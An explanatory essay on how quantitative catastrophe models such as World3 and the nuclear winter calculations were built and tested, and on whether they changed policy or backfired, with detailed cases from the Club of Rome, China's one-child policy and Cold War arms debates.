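# When quantitative catastrophe models have changed policy, and when they backfired

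## What a catastrophe model is, and how to tell whether it changed a policy

A catastrophe model is a set of equations or a simulation that turns assumptions about a disaster into numbers such as deaths, degrees of cooling or dates. Governments use such models where they lack experience or where gaining it would do too much harm. Since the early 1970s, researchers have built them for the exhaustion of natural resources, nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause), epidemics and artificial intelligence. Examples include Imperial College London's Report 9 on COVID-19, published in March 2020, and AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Many of the builders hoped to change what governments do, but it is harder to tell whether they succeeded than a model's fame would suggest.

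### What goes in and what comes out

If an outbreak infects half of a town of 100,000 people and kills one in a hundred of the infected, 500 people die. The share of people infected and the death rate among them are parameters, which are numbers that a modeller measures or guesses and then feeds into the model. If the death rate turns out to be one in two hundred, the estimate drops to 250 deaths and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

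If people stay at home once they see their neighbours fall ill, the share infected depends on how bad the outbreak looks. A plain multiplication leaves out this change in behaviour, which is the most important factor, and measuring the death rate more accurately does not fix the omission. Doubt about whether a model has the right equations, rather than the right input numbers, is called structural uncertainty. It is harder to deal with than doubt about the inputs, because a modeller can run a program a thousand times with different parameters and publish the range of results, but that range does not include the effect of a mechanism missing from the equations.

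The 500 deaths are a scenario when the modeller claims only that they would follow if half the town fell ill. They become a forecast when somebody claims that half the town will fall ill. Events can show a forecast to be wrong but cannot refute a scenario whose assumptions never came about, which makes scenarios safer to publish and easy to misread. *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), from the US Congress's research office, the Office of Technology Assessment, made a finer distinction, among four types of forecast that can easily appear in the same report. The types are unconditional predictions; conditional forecasts, which hold only under stated assumptions; exploratory forecasts, which range over many possible futures without much concern for how plausible each is; and normative forecasts, which start from a desired future and work back to the policies that would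 produce it.

A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that it prompts people to prevent the outcome it predicted and so looks wrong afterwards. If the town closes its schools and 20 people die, the forecast of 500 deaths will look foolish to anyone who forgets that the schools were closed.

Modellers can rarely test a catastrophe model on the catastrophe itself, because the event has not happened or happened only once, under other conditions. If the warning works, it never will happen. They test the model indirectly instead, by running it over past decades to see whether it reproduces them, checking single equations against measurements, and comparing rival models. The Office of Technology Assessment found no generally accepted test of realism for models of the whole world economy and environment. In *Groping in the Dark* (1982), which Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann edited from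 the proceedings of a modelling conference, one contributor also complained that nobody had yet treated the models as competing theories, for example by running the food or population sectors of several models under the same conditions to see where their results differed.

### What counts as influence

There is a good case that a model changed a policy when three conditions are met. First, there is a dated decision, such as a law, a treaty, a budget line or an order to close schools. Second, records show that the people who made the decision had seen the model's result. Minutes or briefing papers from the time are better evidence of this than memoirs. Third, there is some reason to think they would otherwise have decided differently. For example, they may have already drafted another plan and dropped it, a similar government without the model may have chosen differently, or the text of the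 rule may include a number from the model.

The last requirement is the hardest for most claims to meet. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) points out that research evidence blends with everything else that reaches an official, which makes it hard to isolate what determined a decision. Some officials use research without knowing it. A claim that fails the tests may therefore still be true, but the influence is undocumented and is best described as "asserted".

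Models also influence policy in different ways. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) takes its categories from the sociologist Carol Weiss. In instrumental use, officials apply a result directly to a decision. The council's clearest example is the US census, whose counts determine by formula how many seats in Congress each state gets. In conceptual use, research changes how officials think about a problem and which options they consider, perhaps years before any decision. In tactical use, people cite research to support or attack a proposal. Other scholars add symbolic use, in which an organisation gathers evidence but does not intend to let it affect the decision, which it may already have made.

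The council regarded direct application as the exception and judged that officials more often use science to justify an opinion they already hold than to form a new one. It also warned that the boundaries between these uses blur, because nobody can observe what an official is thinking. That warning matters most for conceptual use, which often leaves no dated decision to examine. A model that changed how a generation thought could fail all three tests, as could one that merely sold well, and it would be hard to tell them apart from the outside.

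### Four ways to backfire

A model backfires when its use in public debate harms its authors' reputations, the use of models in general, or the cause it was meant to support. The cases since the 1970s fall into four patterns.

- A forecast visibly fails. The date arrives, or the epidemic ends, with nothing like the predicted harm, and opponents quote the number for decades. A scenario can suffer the same fate if enough readers took it for a forecast.
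- Success removes the evidence for the warning. Here a self-defeating forecast does its political damage: the government acts, the harm stays small, and critics conclude that there was never any danger. On the surface this is indistinguishable from a failed forecast. Telling them apart takes an estimate of what would have happened without the action, which usually means another model.
- Whoever holds power resets the number. Once a regulation depends on a model's output, changing a parameter or two becomes a cheap way to change the regulation. US officials knew the temptation early. A government study of 1980, which the Office of Technology Assessment quoted at length, observed that agencies often found projections helpful "as weapons in the adversary process" of defending their own programmes.
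- The warning strengthens the policy it opposed. A calculation meant to discredit nuclear arsenals, for instance, can serve a government as an argument for a missile shield.

### World3 and The Limits to Growth

The tests are easiest to illustrate with a well-known model, World3. In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, academics and civil servants worried about the world's direction, looked for a way to study global problems as one system. Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had founded system dynamics, a method of simulating quantities that feed back on one another, had a simple model of the world running within three weeks. With $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation, a team under his colleague Dennis Meadows then took less than two years to produce World3, a larger model, and a popular book about it, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Meadows,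 Meadows and colleagues. The book came out before the technical documentation was ready.

World3 has about 200 equations and covers the years from 1900 to 2100. It represents the planet as a single region with five connected parts: population, natural resources, capital, agriculture and pollution. Life expectancy, for example, rises with food per person until food reaches about four times the world average, and with health services after a delay of about 20 years. Life expectancy sets the death rate, which helps determine the population, and a larger population leaves less of the available food for each person.

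In the "standard run", where the trends since 1900 continue, industry and population grow exponentially while resources shrink. Extracting what remains takes a growing share of capital, leaving less to invest in farming and other sectors. Output falls, and eventually food and medical services decline so far that deaths exceed births. The team tried doubling the resources, doubling farm yields, strict pollution control, "unlimited" nuclear power with recycling, and perfect but voluntary birth control. Population and industry sometimes grew larger first, but all of these runs ended in collapse before 2100. A package of policies starting in 1975 avoided collapse. It included two-child families, a halt to the growth of industrial capital, and a three-quarters cut in resource use and pollution per unit of output. Population then settled at about 6 billion. The same package no longer worked when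 the team delayed it to 2000.

All these runs vary the inputs, but the problem was in World3's equations, which left out any steady, cost-free improvement in technology. Most rival models included it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a strong enough assumption of technical progress removes the collapse from World3 entirely. The Latin American World Model, which the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina built to refute World3, assumed progress of 1 percent a year. Without that progress, Africa and Asia ran short of land in the model and their economies collapsed. A reader who wanted to know whether the world was heading for disaster therefore had to judge how fast technology would improve, and no run of either model could settle that.

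Economists criticized this kind of weakness. William Nordhaus, later a central figure in climate economics, attacked Forrester's earlier version of the model in "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", published in the *Economic Journal* in December 1973. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics*. A group at the University of Sussex wrote a critique longer than the book. Allen (1975), at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Meadows overstated how suitable their model was as a policy tool.

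The book's worst publicity came from a table that had no part in World3. It listed known reserves of 19 resources and worked out how long they would last if consumption kept growing. If reserves would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r* per year, they last

ln(1 + *rs*) / *r* years.

*The Limits to Growth* calculated that known petroleum reserves, which would last 31 years at constant consumption (*s*), would last about 20 years if consumption grew by 3.9% a year (*r* = 0.039), or 50 if true reserves were five times as large. The arithmetic is sound, but the scenario is not very informative, because known reserves grow as people look for more oil. Environmental groups and sceptics alike read the figures as dates of exhaustion, and when oil had not run out by 1992, sceptics cited this as a failed forecast. *The Limits to Growth* was partly to blame for that reading.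 It called its projections predictions only in a very limited sense, but it also described growth followed by collapse as "the basic behavior mode of the world system", which is hard to read as a conditional claim.

Later data have not confirmed the model either. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, compared the scenarios with later data and judged the model "still prescient" after 50 years. Herrington belongs to a Club of Rome commission, but the larger problem is that the standard run shows growth until the collapse begins, so decades of data that match the growth are weak evidence about the collapse.

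*The Limits to Growth*, the book based on the World3 model, had more readers than any earlier work based on a catastrophe model. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* puts its sales at 10 million copies, while an article in The Nation, also titled *The Limits to Growth*, puts them at 12 million, in 37 languages. The Nation also credits the book with teaching scientists and policymakers to see ecological problems as planetary and connected, which is a plausible claim of conceptual use. But Nordhaus (1992) recalled that the debate found an eager audience because people were already anxious about population and pollution and, from 1973, about oil prices. The book may have shaped public concern or benefited from concern that already existed.

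There is little evidence that the book influenced government decisions. In February 1972, before it appeared, Sicco Mansholt, the European commissioner for agriculture, wrote to the Commission's president about the MIT work and urged a new economic policy. Het Nieuwe Instituut, a Dutch museum, dates the letter to 14 February, while The Brussels Times' *The European Green Deal 50 years ago* gives 9 February. The letter proves that a senior official had seen the result and took it seriously, but it contains no decision, and Mansholt himself doubted that the Commission could make concrete proposals. In the Netherlands, Canon van Nederland's *1972 Limits to Growth* links the book to a 1979 white paper and to stronger Dutch support for environmental protection, but does not document how the book contributed to either. The modellers did not claim much more influence than this. Donella Meadows,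 another of the book's authors, told the conference on which *Groping in the Dark* is based that clients responsible for long-term global issues were "almost non-existent".

The influence of the model's opponents is easier to trace. The Bariloche group developed a version of its own model for the International Labour Organization, whose 1976 World Employment Conference received it warmly and formally adopted "basic needs" as a target of development. But many delegates may have wanted such a target even without the model.

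The most consequential descendant of the work associated with the Club of Rome was Song Jian's model in China. According to Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, Song, a missile scientist, altered that work freely and used it to persuade China's leaders between 1978 and 1980 that allowing one child per couple was the only solution. China Daily, a state newspaper, reports that he projected a population of more than 1.4 billion by 2000 and four billion by 2050 unless growth slowed. The decision can be dated, and the people who made it had seen the numbers.

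China's leaders did not need Song's equations to want fewer births. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte and colleagues, 2015) shows that the state was already enforcing birth limits by coercion in the early 1970s, that annual population growth fell from 2.5 percent in 1970 to 1.57 percent in 1975, and that as much as three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy began. The equations can plausibly account for the step from the limits of the 1970s, two children in the cities and three in the countryside, to one.

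## How nuclear winter is calculated

All temperature estimates for nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, come from models. Researchers start with a list of targets, estimate how much smoke the fires would produce, and then estimate how much light and warmth would still reach the ground. The target list and smoke estimate rely heavily on guesswork. The rest is mostly physics, but it is applied to an atmosphere unlike any that people have measured.

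When the US National Academy of Sciences studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war in 1975, it considered fallout and the ozone layer but not smoke. Two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, examined the smoke in the journal *Ambio* in 1982. According to *Nuclear winter*, a review for physicists by Levi and Rothman (1985), Crutzen and Birks estimated how much sunlight would be lost if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest, and suggested that cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke. Noon sunlight at the ground would fall by a factor of at least two and possibly more than a hundred, according to a passage from their paper on the website AZ Quotes. They did not try to predict temperatures (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*).

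A year later, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated the temperatures. Their paper is nicknamed TTAPS, after their initials. They had already modelled volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and Martian dust storms. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", as Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* reported at the time.

### From warheads to smoke

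In the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), a committee of the Academy's research arm wrote the first half of the calculation as one equation. Apart from a factor for converting units, it is

*E* = *Y* × *A* × *m* × *f* × *ε*

Here *E* is the mass of smoke, *Y* the explosive yield that starts fires effectively, *A* the area each megaton sets alight, *m* the fuel per square metre, *f* the fraction of it that burns, and *ε* the share of the burned material that becomes lasting smoke. (A megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT.) For cities, the committee chose 1,000 megatons, 250 square kilometres per megaton, 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, 75 percent burned and 2 percent turned into smoke. Multiplying these gives 150 teragrams (Tg), or 150 million tonnes. Forest fires added 30 Tg, for a total of 180 Tg.

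Modellers have to assume which targets are hit. The TTAPS baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons, with 1,000 falling on cities and industry and the rest on military sites. That fifth of the yield produced about 60 percent of the smoke. The choice of targets therefore matters more than the size of the war. SCOPE's *Executive Summary*, from an international scientific committee on environmental problems, also states that the effects of smoke depended more on the number of explosions over cities and industrial centres than on any other assumption about the exchange.

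**The area set alight.** Modellers base their estimates of burned area on the only two nuclear attacks on cities. A bomb of about 12 kilotons burned some 13 square kilometres of Hiroshima, while one of about 20 kilotons burned only 7 in Nagasaki, because hills shielded much of the city from the flash. From these two results, which differ threefold in area burned per kiloton, modellers have to extrapolate to weapons dozens of times as powerful. They also have to guess how far the burned areas would overlap, since a war plan might aim 60 warheads at Moscow alone. The TTAPS figure for burned city, about 240,000 square kilometres, covers nearly every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world. Levi and Rothman thought this very improbable unless both alliances set out to burn each other's cities.

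**Fuel** is the easiest quantity to measure, because surveyors can count what buildings contain. The committee's figure of 40 kilograms per square metre now looks high. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) cites a detailed inventory that put American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, and a study of Washington, D.C., in which fuel per resident ranged from 3,200 to 37,900 kilograms depending on land use. The early numbers for forests and other rural land were even less reliable. *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986) acknowledged a new study that found 10 to 100 times less fuel burning there than earlier studies had assumed, though a later analysis raised that study's figures about tenfold.

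Most data on how much burned material becomes smoke come from small laboratory fires, and SCOPE questioned whether they apply to a burning city. The committee assumed that 4 percent of the burned material becomes smoke and that half of the smoke immediately washes out as "black rain", the sooty rain that fell on Hiroshima. Turco conceded that nobody knew the true fraction washed out, but he thought 30 to 50 percent was reasonable.

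The equation multiplies these quantities, so their errors multiply too. Levi and Rothman gave plausible ranges for the outer parts of cities, the largest source of smoke: 57,000 to 228,000 square kilometres on fire, 10 to 40 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, 1 to 4 percent of that fuel turned into smoke, and 50 to 100 percent of the smoke surviving the rain. Each range spans at most a factor of four, but multiplying the low ends gives about 3 Tg of smoke and multiplying the high ends gives about 365 Tg, 128 times as much.

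The guesses are probably not all wrong in the same direction. Levi and Rothman treated all values within each range as equally probable, so that high and low errors could offset each other, and still got 4 to 318 Tg for all the fires together. The committee's range was 20 to 650 Tg.

### From smoke to darkness

How long smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes soot within days. At around 10 kilometres, soot may survive for a week or two. In the stratosphere, which begins at roughly 13 kilometres over the northern mid-latitudes and has almost no rain, fine particles can remain for more than a year. Observers have seen forest-fire plumes reach 1 to 5 kilometres, and the plume over Hamburg in the Second World War may have reached 13. The committee assumed that smoke would be spread evenly from the ground to 9 kilometres. It also assumed that half the smoke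 in the lower layers would disappear in three days and half of the rest in about a month.

Smoke can also rise further because it absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air. In one simulation that Levi and Rothman described, 170 Tg of smoke started at 2 to 5 kilometres in July, and some of it rose to 15 to 25 kilometres. Three weeks later, ten times as much smoke remained as in a run without this heating. The early TTAPS calculation left out this effect, which makes the cold last longer.

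The next step needs only a pocket calculator. The TTAPS baseline produced about 225 Tg of smoke, or 225 × 10¹² grams, and the Northern Hemisphere covers 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres. An even layer would therefore hold 0.88 grams above each square metre. Each gram of such smoke absorbs as much light as a black surface of about 2 square metres. Multiplying the two gives the optical depth, a pure number that measures how opaque a layer is:

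0.88 × 2 ≈ 1.76

The share of overhead sunlight that passes through the smoke without being absorbed is *e*^(−optical depth). For an optical depth of 1.76, that is 17 percent. With one-thirtieth as much smoke, 7.5 Tg, the optical depth is 0.06 and 94 percent gets through.

| Smoke over the hemisphere (Tg) | Grams per square metre | Optical depth (absorption) | Overhead sunlight not absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
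| 450 | 1.76 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 225 | 0.88 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 45 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 7.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 94% |

The sun is rarely overhead. When it is 30 degrees above the horizon, its rays cross twice as much smoke as they would from overhead, and only 3 percent of the light gets through the baseline smoke. Smoke scatters light as well as absorbing it. *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, the climate chapter of the committee's report, gives 5.5 square metres per gram for scattering and absorption combined. At that value, less than 1 percent of the direct beam gets through the baseline smoke and 85 percent gets through the smaller amount, but some of the scattered light still reaches the ground.

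Because of the exponential, the results depend mainly on the soot injection, the mass of black smoke that reaches the upper atmosphere. At the top of the table, an error of a factor of two hardly matters, since either amount leaves the ground dark. The committee found that its baseline was deep in this saturated range, and that the loss of light and warmth would shrink rapidly once the smoke fell below about 40 to 50 Tg. Levi and Rothman's range of 4 to 318 Tg spans that threshold, so the uncertainty in the inputs in 1985 allowed anything from a slight haze to near-darkness.

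### From darkness to cold

Fine smoke cools the ground because it blocks sunlight far better than it blocks the infrared radiation by which the ground loses heat. The smoke has to be high up to cool the ground strongly. In a deliberately crude calculation by Levi and Rothman, the surface temperature fell from 30°C to −39°C when the smoke lay above the atmosphere's greenhouse gases, but only to 9°C when it lay below them, because the gases then sent much of the smoke's heat back down.

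*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues, 1983) calculated the cooling with a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single vertical column of air and computes how radiation and rising air carry heat up and down it. In the model, smoke covered the whole hemisphere evenly from the start. The model had no winds to move the smoke and no seasons, and it used the year's average sunlight. The main results were for a planet without oceans. In the baseline war, the temperature fell by 30 to 35°C within about three weeks, and land temperatures reached −15 to −25°C. They were still below normal a year later.

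The group knew that oceans would reduce these temperature drops. From further model runs that included a sea surface, it estimated that the drops would be about 30 percent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 percent smaller near coasts.

Its most quoted result was that only 100 megatons dropped on cities could cause a nuclear winter. This attack used 2 percent of the baseline's yield but made 60 percent as much smoke. Levi and Rothman traced this to the choice of targets and the assumptions about fuel and smoke. The bombs all fell on the densely built centres of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. The group had also doubled the fuel in those centres and the share of each city they occupied, and more than doubled the fraction of fuel that became lasting smoke. Together, the changed parameters raised the smoke nearly tenfold. With the baseline's parameters, the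 same attack would have made roughly 15 Tg of smoke, which by the arithmetic above would have absorbed about a tenth of the overhead sunlight. The 100-megaton case showed that a small war could be enough under particular assumptions, but many people cited it as a general threshold.

### Livermore, the Academy and "nuclear autumn"

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had checked the idea before the TTAPS paper appeared. In an internal report dated 15 August, *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983) assumed a war of 5,300 megatons and 208 Tg of smoke. They found that visible light at the surface could fall by 90 percent or more and that land in the mid-latitudes would cool by 5 to 30°C, depending on distance from the sea. A two-dimensional model, which also followed the smoke's spread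 north and south, gave an average cooling of 5 to 10°C for the hemisphere's land. They doubted some of the TTAPS inputs, suggesting, for example, that cities might hold only 15 kilograms of fuel per square metre and that the fraction that became smoke might be ten times lower. They warned that the total mass of smoke could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

The Pentagon asked the National Research Council for its own assessment in early 1983, and the council released it in December 1984. Its baseline was a war of 6,500 megatons, about half the world's arsenal, which produced the 180 Tg of smoke calculated above. The committee concluded that severe effects on the climate were possible and should be included in any analysis of nuclear war, but it did not endorse any specific number. Frank Press, the council's chairman, wrote in the foreword that much of the basic information "simply does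 not exist". One of the Livermore study's leaders still thought that the report had played down the uncertainty about smoke from fires (Knox 1984, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, a memo to colleagues).

The agreement between these three studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they assumed similar wars and similar amounts of smoke. The council's committee also included Turco, Toon and Birks, and it used the TTAPS model for its one-dimensional results. The studies support the physics, since Livermore had its own models and also found severe cooling. They provide much less evidence about whether a war would produce some 200 Tg of smoke.

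Three-dimensional climate models divide the whole atmosphere into boxes and calculate the winds between them. They tested the physics more rigorously than models of a single column of air, and could correct two structural errors that no change to the single-column models' parameters would have revealed.

One omission was the ocean. Water stores so much heat that the sea surface barely cools during a few weeks of darkness, and winds carry that warmth over the land. This warming is strongest near coasts, and the centres of continents can still freeze.

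The other was the even spread of the smoke. Fires start in particular places, and for the first weeks dense clouds drift alongside clear sky. Patchy smoke blocks less light in total, because smoke added to an area that is already dark has almost no light left to absorb. Suppose all 225 Tg sat over one half of the hemisphere. That half would receive only 3 percent of overhead sunlight and the clear half would receive all of it, so the average would be 51 percent instead of 17. In a Livermore simulation of a July war, 150 Tg of smoke cooled the ground beneath it by as much as 30 to 35°C and left large areas nearly untouched. The patches merged after about a month. With a tenth of the smoke, only a few spots cooled, by a few degrees.

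The council had already found that, after accounting for the season, multidimensional models predicted average cooling over the continents a third to a half as large as one-dimensional models did. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, presented the revision to a wide audience in *Foreign Affairs*. In their newer simulations, the smoke moved and washed out as the weather changed. They judged the cooling closer to a "nuclear fall" than a winter, which led to the label "nuclear autumn". They considered the most apocalyptic outcomes very improbable but still expected serious damage.

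Turco disagreed that the new models had overturned the old result. He argued that proper comparisons gave very similar temperature drops, and pointed to simulations in which land cooled by up to 35°C within a week of a summer war. The disagreement was partly about which number to compare. Estimates of the worst cooling in the middle of a continent had changed little since 1983, while estimates of the average cooling over all land had fallen a good deal. The revision mattered because the average is usually the better guide to a country's harvest. But it concerned the effect of a given mass of smoke, and the mass used in the three-dimensional models still came from multiplying the same uncertain estimates of targets, fuel and fire.

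## What nuclear winter changed in the Cold War

Nuclear winter reached the public on 30 October 1983, when Carl Sagan, an astronomer famous from television and one of the five TTAPS authors, described it in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. A conference in Washington opened the next day, and the paper came out in *Science* on 23 December. The conference organisers had hired a public-relations agency, Porter & Novelli, in April, according to Reason magazine's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account. Although the publicity preceded publication, almost 100 scientists had already examined the findings at a closed meeting in Massachusetts that April. Unredacted's *Weekend Read Documents from the Origin of Nuclear Winter Theory* (2022) recounts that two of the authors, who worked for NASA, faced institutional pressure not to present their work.

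### Sagan's threshold

Sagan made the policy argument that winter in *Foreign Affairs*. His article, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, estimated that "very roughly" 500 to 2,000 warheads would be enough to trigger nuclear winter. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind meant for each other's homelands. An accident, a miscalculation or a mad leader could bring on nuclear winter only while arsenals stayed above the threshold. Sagan therefore called for cuts of more than 90 percent, and argued that deterrence would survive them because governments in the 1950s and 1960s had considered around a thousand warheads sufficient to deter an attack.

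Sagan thought the threshold also made a first strike less tempting. An attacker would need some 2,200 to 4,500 warheads to destroy the other side's missile silos, bomber bases and command posts. That is above the threshold, so the attacker would ruin its own climate even if the victim never fired back.

He used the same number to argue against the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan had proposed in March 1983. Optimists expected 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles to get through it. Five percent of 18,000 warheads is 900, which is already within the range for a catastrophe. He also considered small, accurate warheads that burrow before they explode and so start few fires. They might spare the climate, but he feared they would be ideal for a first strike.

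The weakest part of the argument was its threshold number of warheads. The amount of smoke from 1,000 warheads depends on where they fall, and the TTAPS group's 100-megaton attack, which used that many, produced a nuclear winter only under special assumptions. Sagan admitted that the threshold was crude. He argued that a prudent government should stay below the bottom of his estimated range, but that advice persuades only people who already accept that the range is about right.

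### What Congress asked and what the Pentagon answered

Congress held its first hearings on the subject in September 1982, after Crutzen and Birks published their paper on smoke. Sagan, other nuclear winter scientists and their critics testified several times in 1984 and again in March 1985, as Scouras and colleagues recount. In the defence authorization act for 1985, Congress ordered the secretary of defence to review the science and evaluate what it meant for nuclear weapons, arms control and civil defence. The secretary also had to explain how policy would take account of the science and report on how the Soviet Union was using it.

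In a 17-page reply, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Weinberger (1985) accepted that a major nuclear war could cool the northern mid-latitudes and described the mechanism much as the scientists did. He had "very little confidence" that anyone could soon predict the size of the effect. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had told him that the evidence ruled out neither months of frost nor the absence of any long-term effect. His main example of the uncertainty was a Pentagon-funded study that found 30 to 300 times less smoke from burning countryside than TTAPS had assumed. The example somewhat overstated the uncertainty, because most of the smoke in the TTAPS baseline came from cities.

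Weinberger then argued that the possibility of nuclear winter supported what the administration was already doing:

- **Deterrence.** If nuclear war might be even worse than people had thought, preventing it mattered more, and in his view a strong deterrent prevented it. He rejected the idea that fear of the climate would itself hold the Soviets back, because nobody could be sure that they believed in it.
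- **New weapons.** Over about 20 years the total yield of the American stockpile had fallen nearly fourfold as missiles became more accurate. More accurate weapons with smaller warheads would start fewer fires, so the possibility of climatic effects "adds urgency" to buying them. A freeze on new weapons, which the peace movement wanted, would stop this trend.
- **Missile defence.** Even a single layer of defence might reduce the effects on the atmosphere more than any arms cuts that the Soviets were likely to accept soon.

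Sagan had used the model to argue against a missile shield, and within 18 months the Pentagon was using it to justify one. Both sides could use the same model because they disagreed about strategy, and the atmospheric calculations could not show whether a shield would work or whether the Soviets would agree to deep cuts.

The report is good evidence that top Pentagon officials had seen the result and that it changed little. Weinberger noted that the policies he was defending began before anyone was investigating the climatic effects. He also reported that the agency responsible for civil defence thought it impractical to change anything yet.

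Consultants studied nuclear winter for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office responsible for research on weapons effects. They reported that American planners worked out attacks in detail without considering how much smoke a target would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. They thought this might need to change. For example, if a large strike on missile silos risked a nuclear winter, a smaller strike on the enemy's leaders and command centres might look more attractive. They also warned that smoke could blind the missile shield's sensors, which Weinberger had not mentioned.

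Research was the one area where the government clearly did something new. The Defense Department's spending on nuclear winter research rose from $400,000 in fiscal 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986, and the Department of Energy spent about $2 million a year. The president's science adviser started a programme to coordinate several agencies' work. Congress asked Weinberger to redo his report in 1986 and told the government to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union. The Pentagon had agreed to sponsor the National Research Council's study before Sagan's article appeared, so Crutzen and Birks deserve part of the credit for this response.

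### Soviet science and Soviet propaganda

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan thanked Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations" of the climatic catastrophe. The CIA's secret interagency assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), concluded that the work was not independent and traced it almost entirely to American ideas, data and models. Vladimir Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet researcher, had brought home versions of an American climate model after working at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. He ran a simplified version on a Soviet computer that took 40 hours to do a calculation that an American Cray-1 could do in about eight minutes. The assessment did credit the Soviet group with modest advances in running the first three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter and adding moving smoke in 1984.

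They also described a large, well-coordinated propaganda campaign aimed mainly at the world's scientists, who were supposed to persuade Western publics and governments that the American arsenal was too large. Soviet officials publicly said that the effects were certain and severe, while Soviet scientists privately admitted that large uncertainties remained.

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who was behind much of the research, reportedly said that he had briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. The analysts nevertheless expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy. They wrote that the evidence had not yet convinced Moscow and that Soviet leaders saw no sign that the United States was changing its weapons programmes in response. Three months later, Weinberger likewise would not relax deterrence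 without knowing that Moscow took the danger seriously, so each government could treat the other's inaction as a reason not to act.

The propaganda probably hurt the theory in Washington. Weinberger devoted the last part of his report to it and wrote that it was hard to tell Soviet scientists from propagandists. But the agencies acknowledged in the introduction to their assessment, which the document archive The Black Vault reproduces, that Soviet leaders' private perceptions "are not known".

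### Did it move Reagan and Gorbachev?

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first to eliminate a whole class of American and Soviet nuclear weapons. People sometimes give nuclear winter some of the credit. The journalist Andrew Revkin, for instance, recalled on the public radio programme *The Takeaway* (in an interview written up by the news site The World) that Gorbachev "embraced" the theory, that Reagan talked about it a little, and that it "kind of already did the job" before scientists toned it down.

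Reagan knew about nuclear winter. In an interview on 11 February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), he said that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war would leave no victor because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". He compared the effect to volcanic eruptions in the 1800s that had brought snow in July. A Retro Report documentary shows him using the words "nuclear winter". But he was answering a question about what kind of missile shield he wanted, and he brought up the scientists' warning to explain why he wanted one.

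The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes government records, has a declassified file in which Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Winter or the Effects of a Nuclear War* (2021), a guide to its holdings, lists four folders titled "Nuclear Winter" in the science adviser's papers and three more in the papers of the National Security Council staff who dealt with Europe and the Soviet Union. The subject clearly reached people close to the president, but we can't tell from folder titles what anyone did about it.

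The dates are the main problem with the claim about Reagan. He proposed the "zero option", the removal of all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, on 18 November 1981, even before Crutzen and Birks published. He declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, a year and a half before Sagan's article in *Parade*. The 1987 treaty largely carried out the zero option.

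The evidence that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev is stronger, because he credited the theory himself. In a 2000 interview with Mark Hertsgaard for Salon, he recalled that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. He may have heard about the models from Velikhov, who later advised him on arms control. Weak science could still have persuaded a Soviet leader, particularly when it came from his own Academy. But Gorbachev was speaking 13 years after the treaty, to an interviewer interested in the environment, and he gave a different reason in the surviving notes from the time. In February 1987 he told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that he would separate the talks on intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over Reagan's shield, which made the treaty possible. He described the move as a response to "the state of public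 opinion around the world".

That quotation comes from Boston Review, where the historian Lawrence Wittner argued that the peace movement was the main cause of the treaty. His account, in which nuclear winter plays no part, draws on interviews with many of Reagan's officials. They recalled that demonstrations in Western Europe had frightened allied governments into demanding serious negotiations, and that Congress would not pay for new missiles without such negotiations. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted. Wittner sympathizes with the movement, but some of his evidence comes from officials who had good reason to play down its influence.

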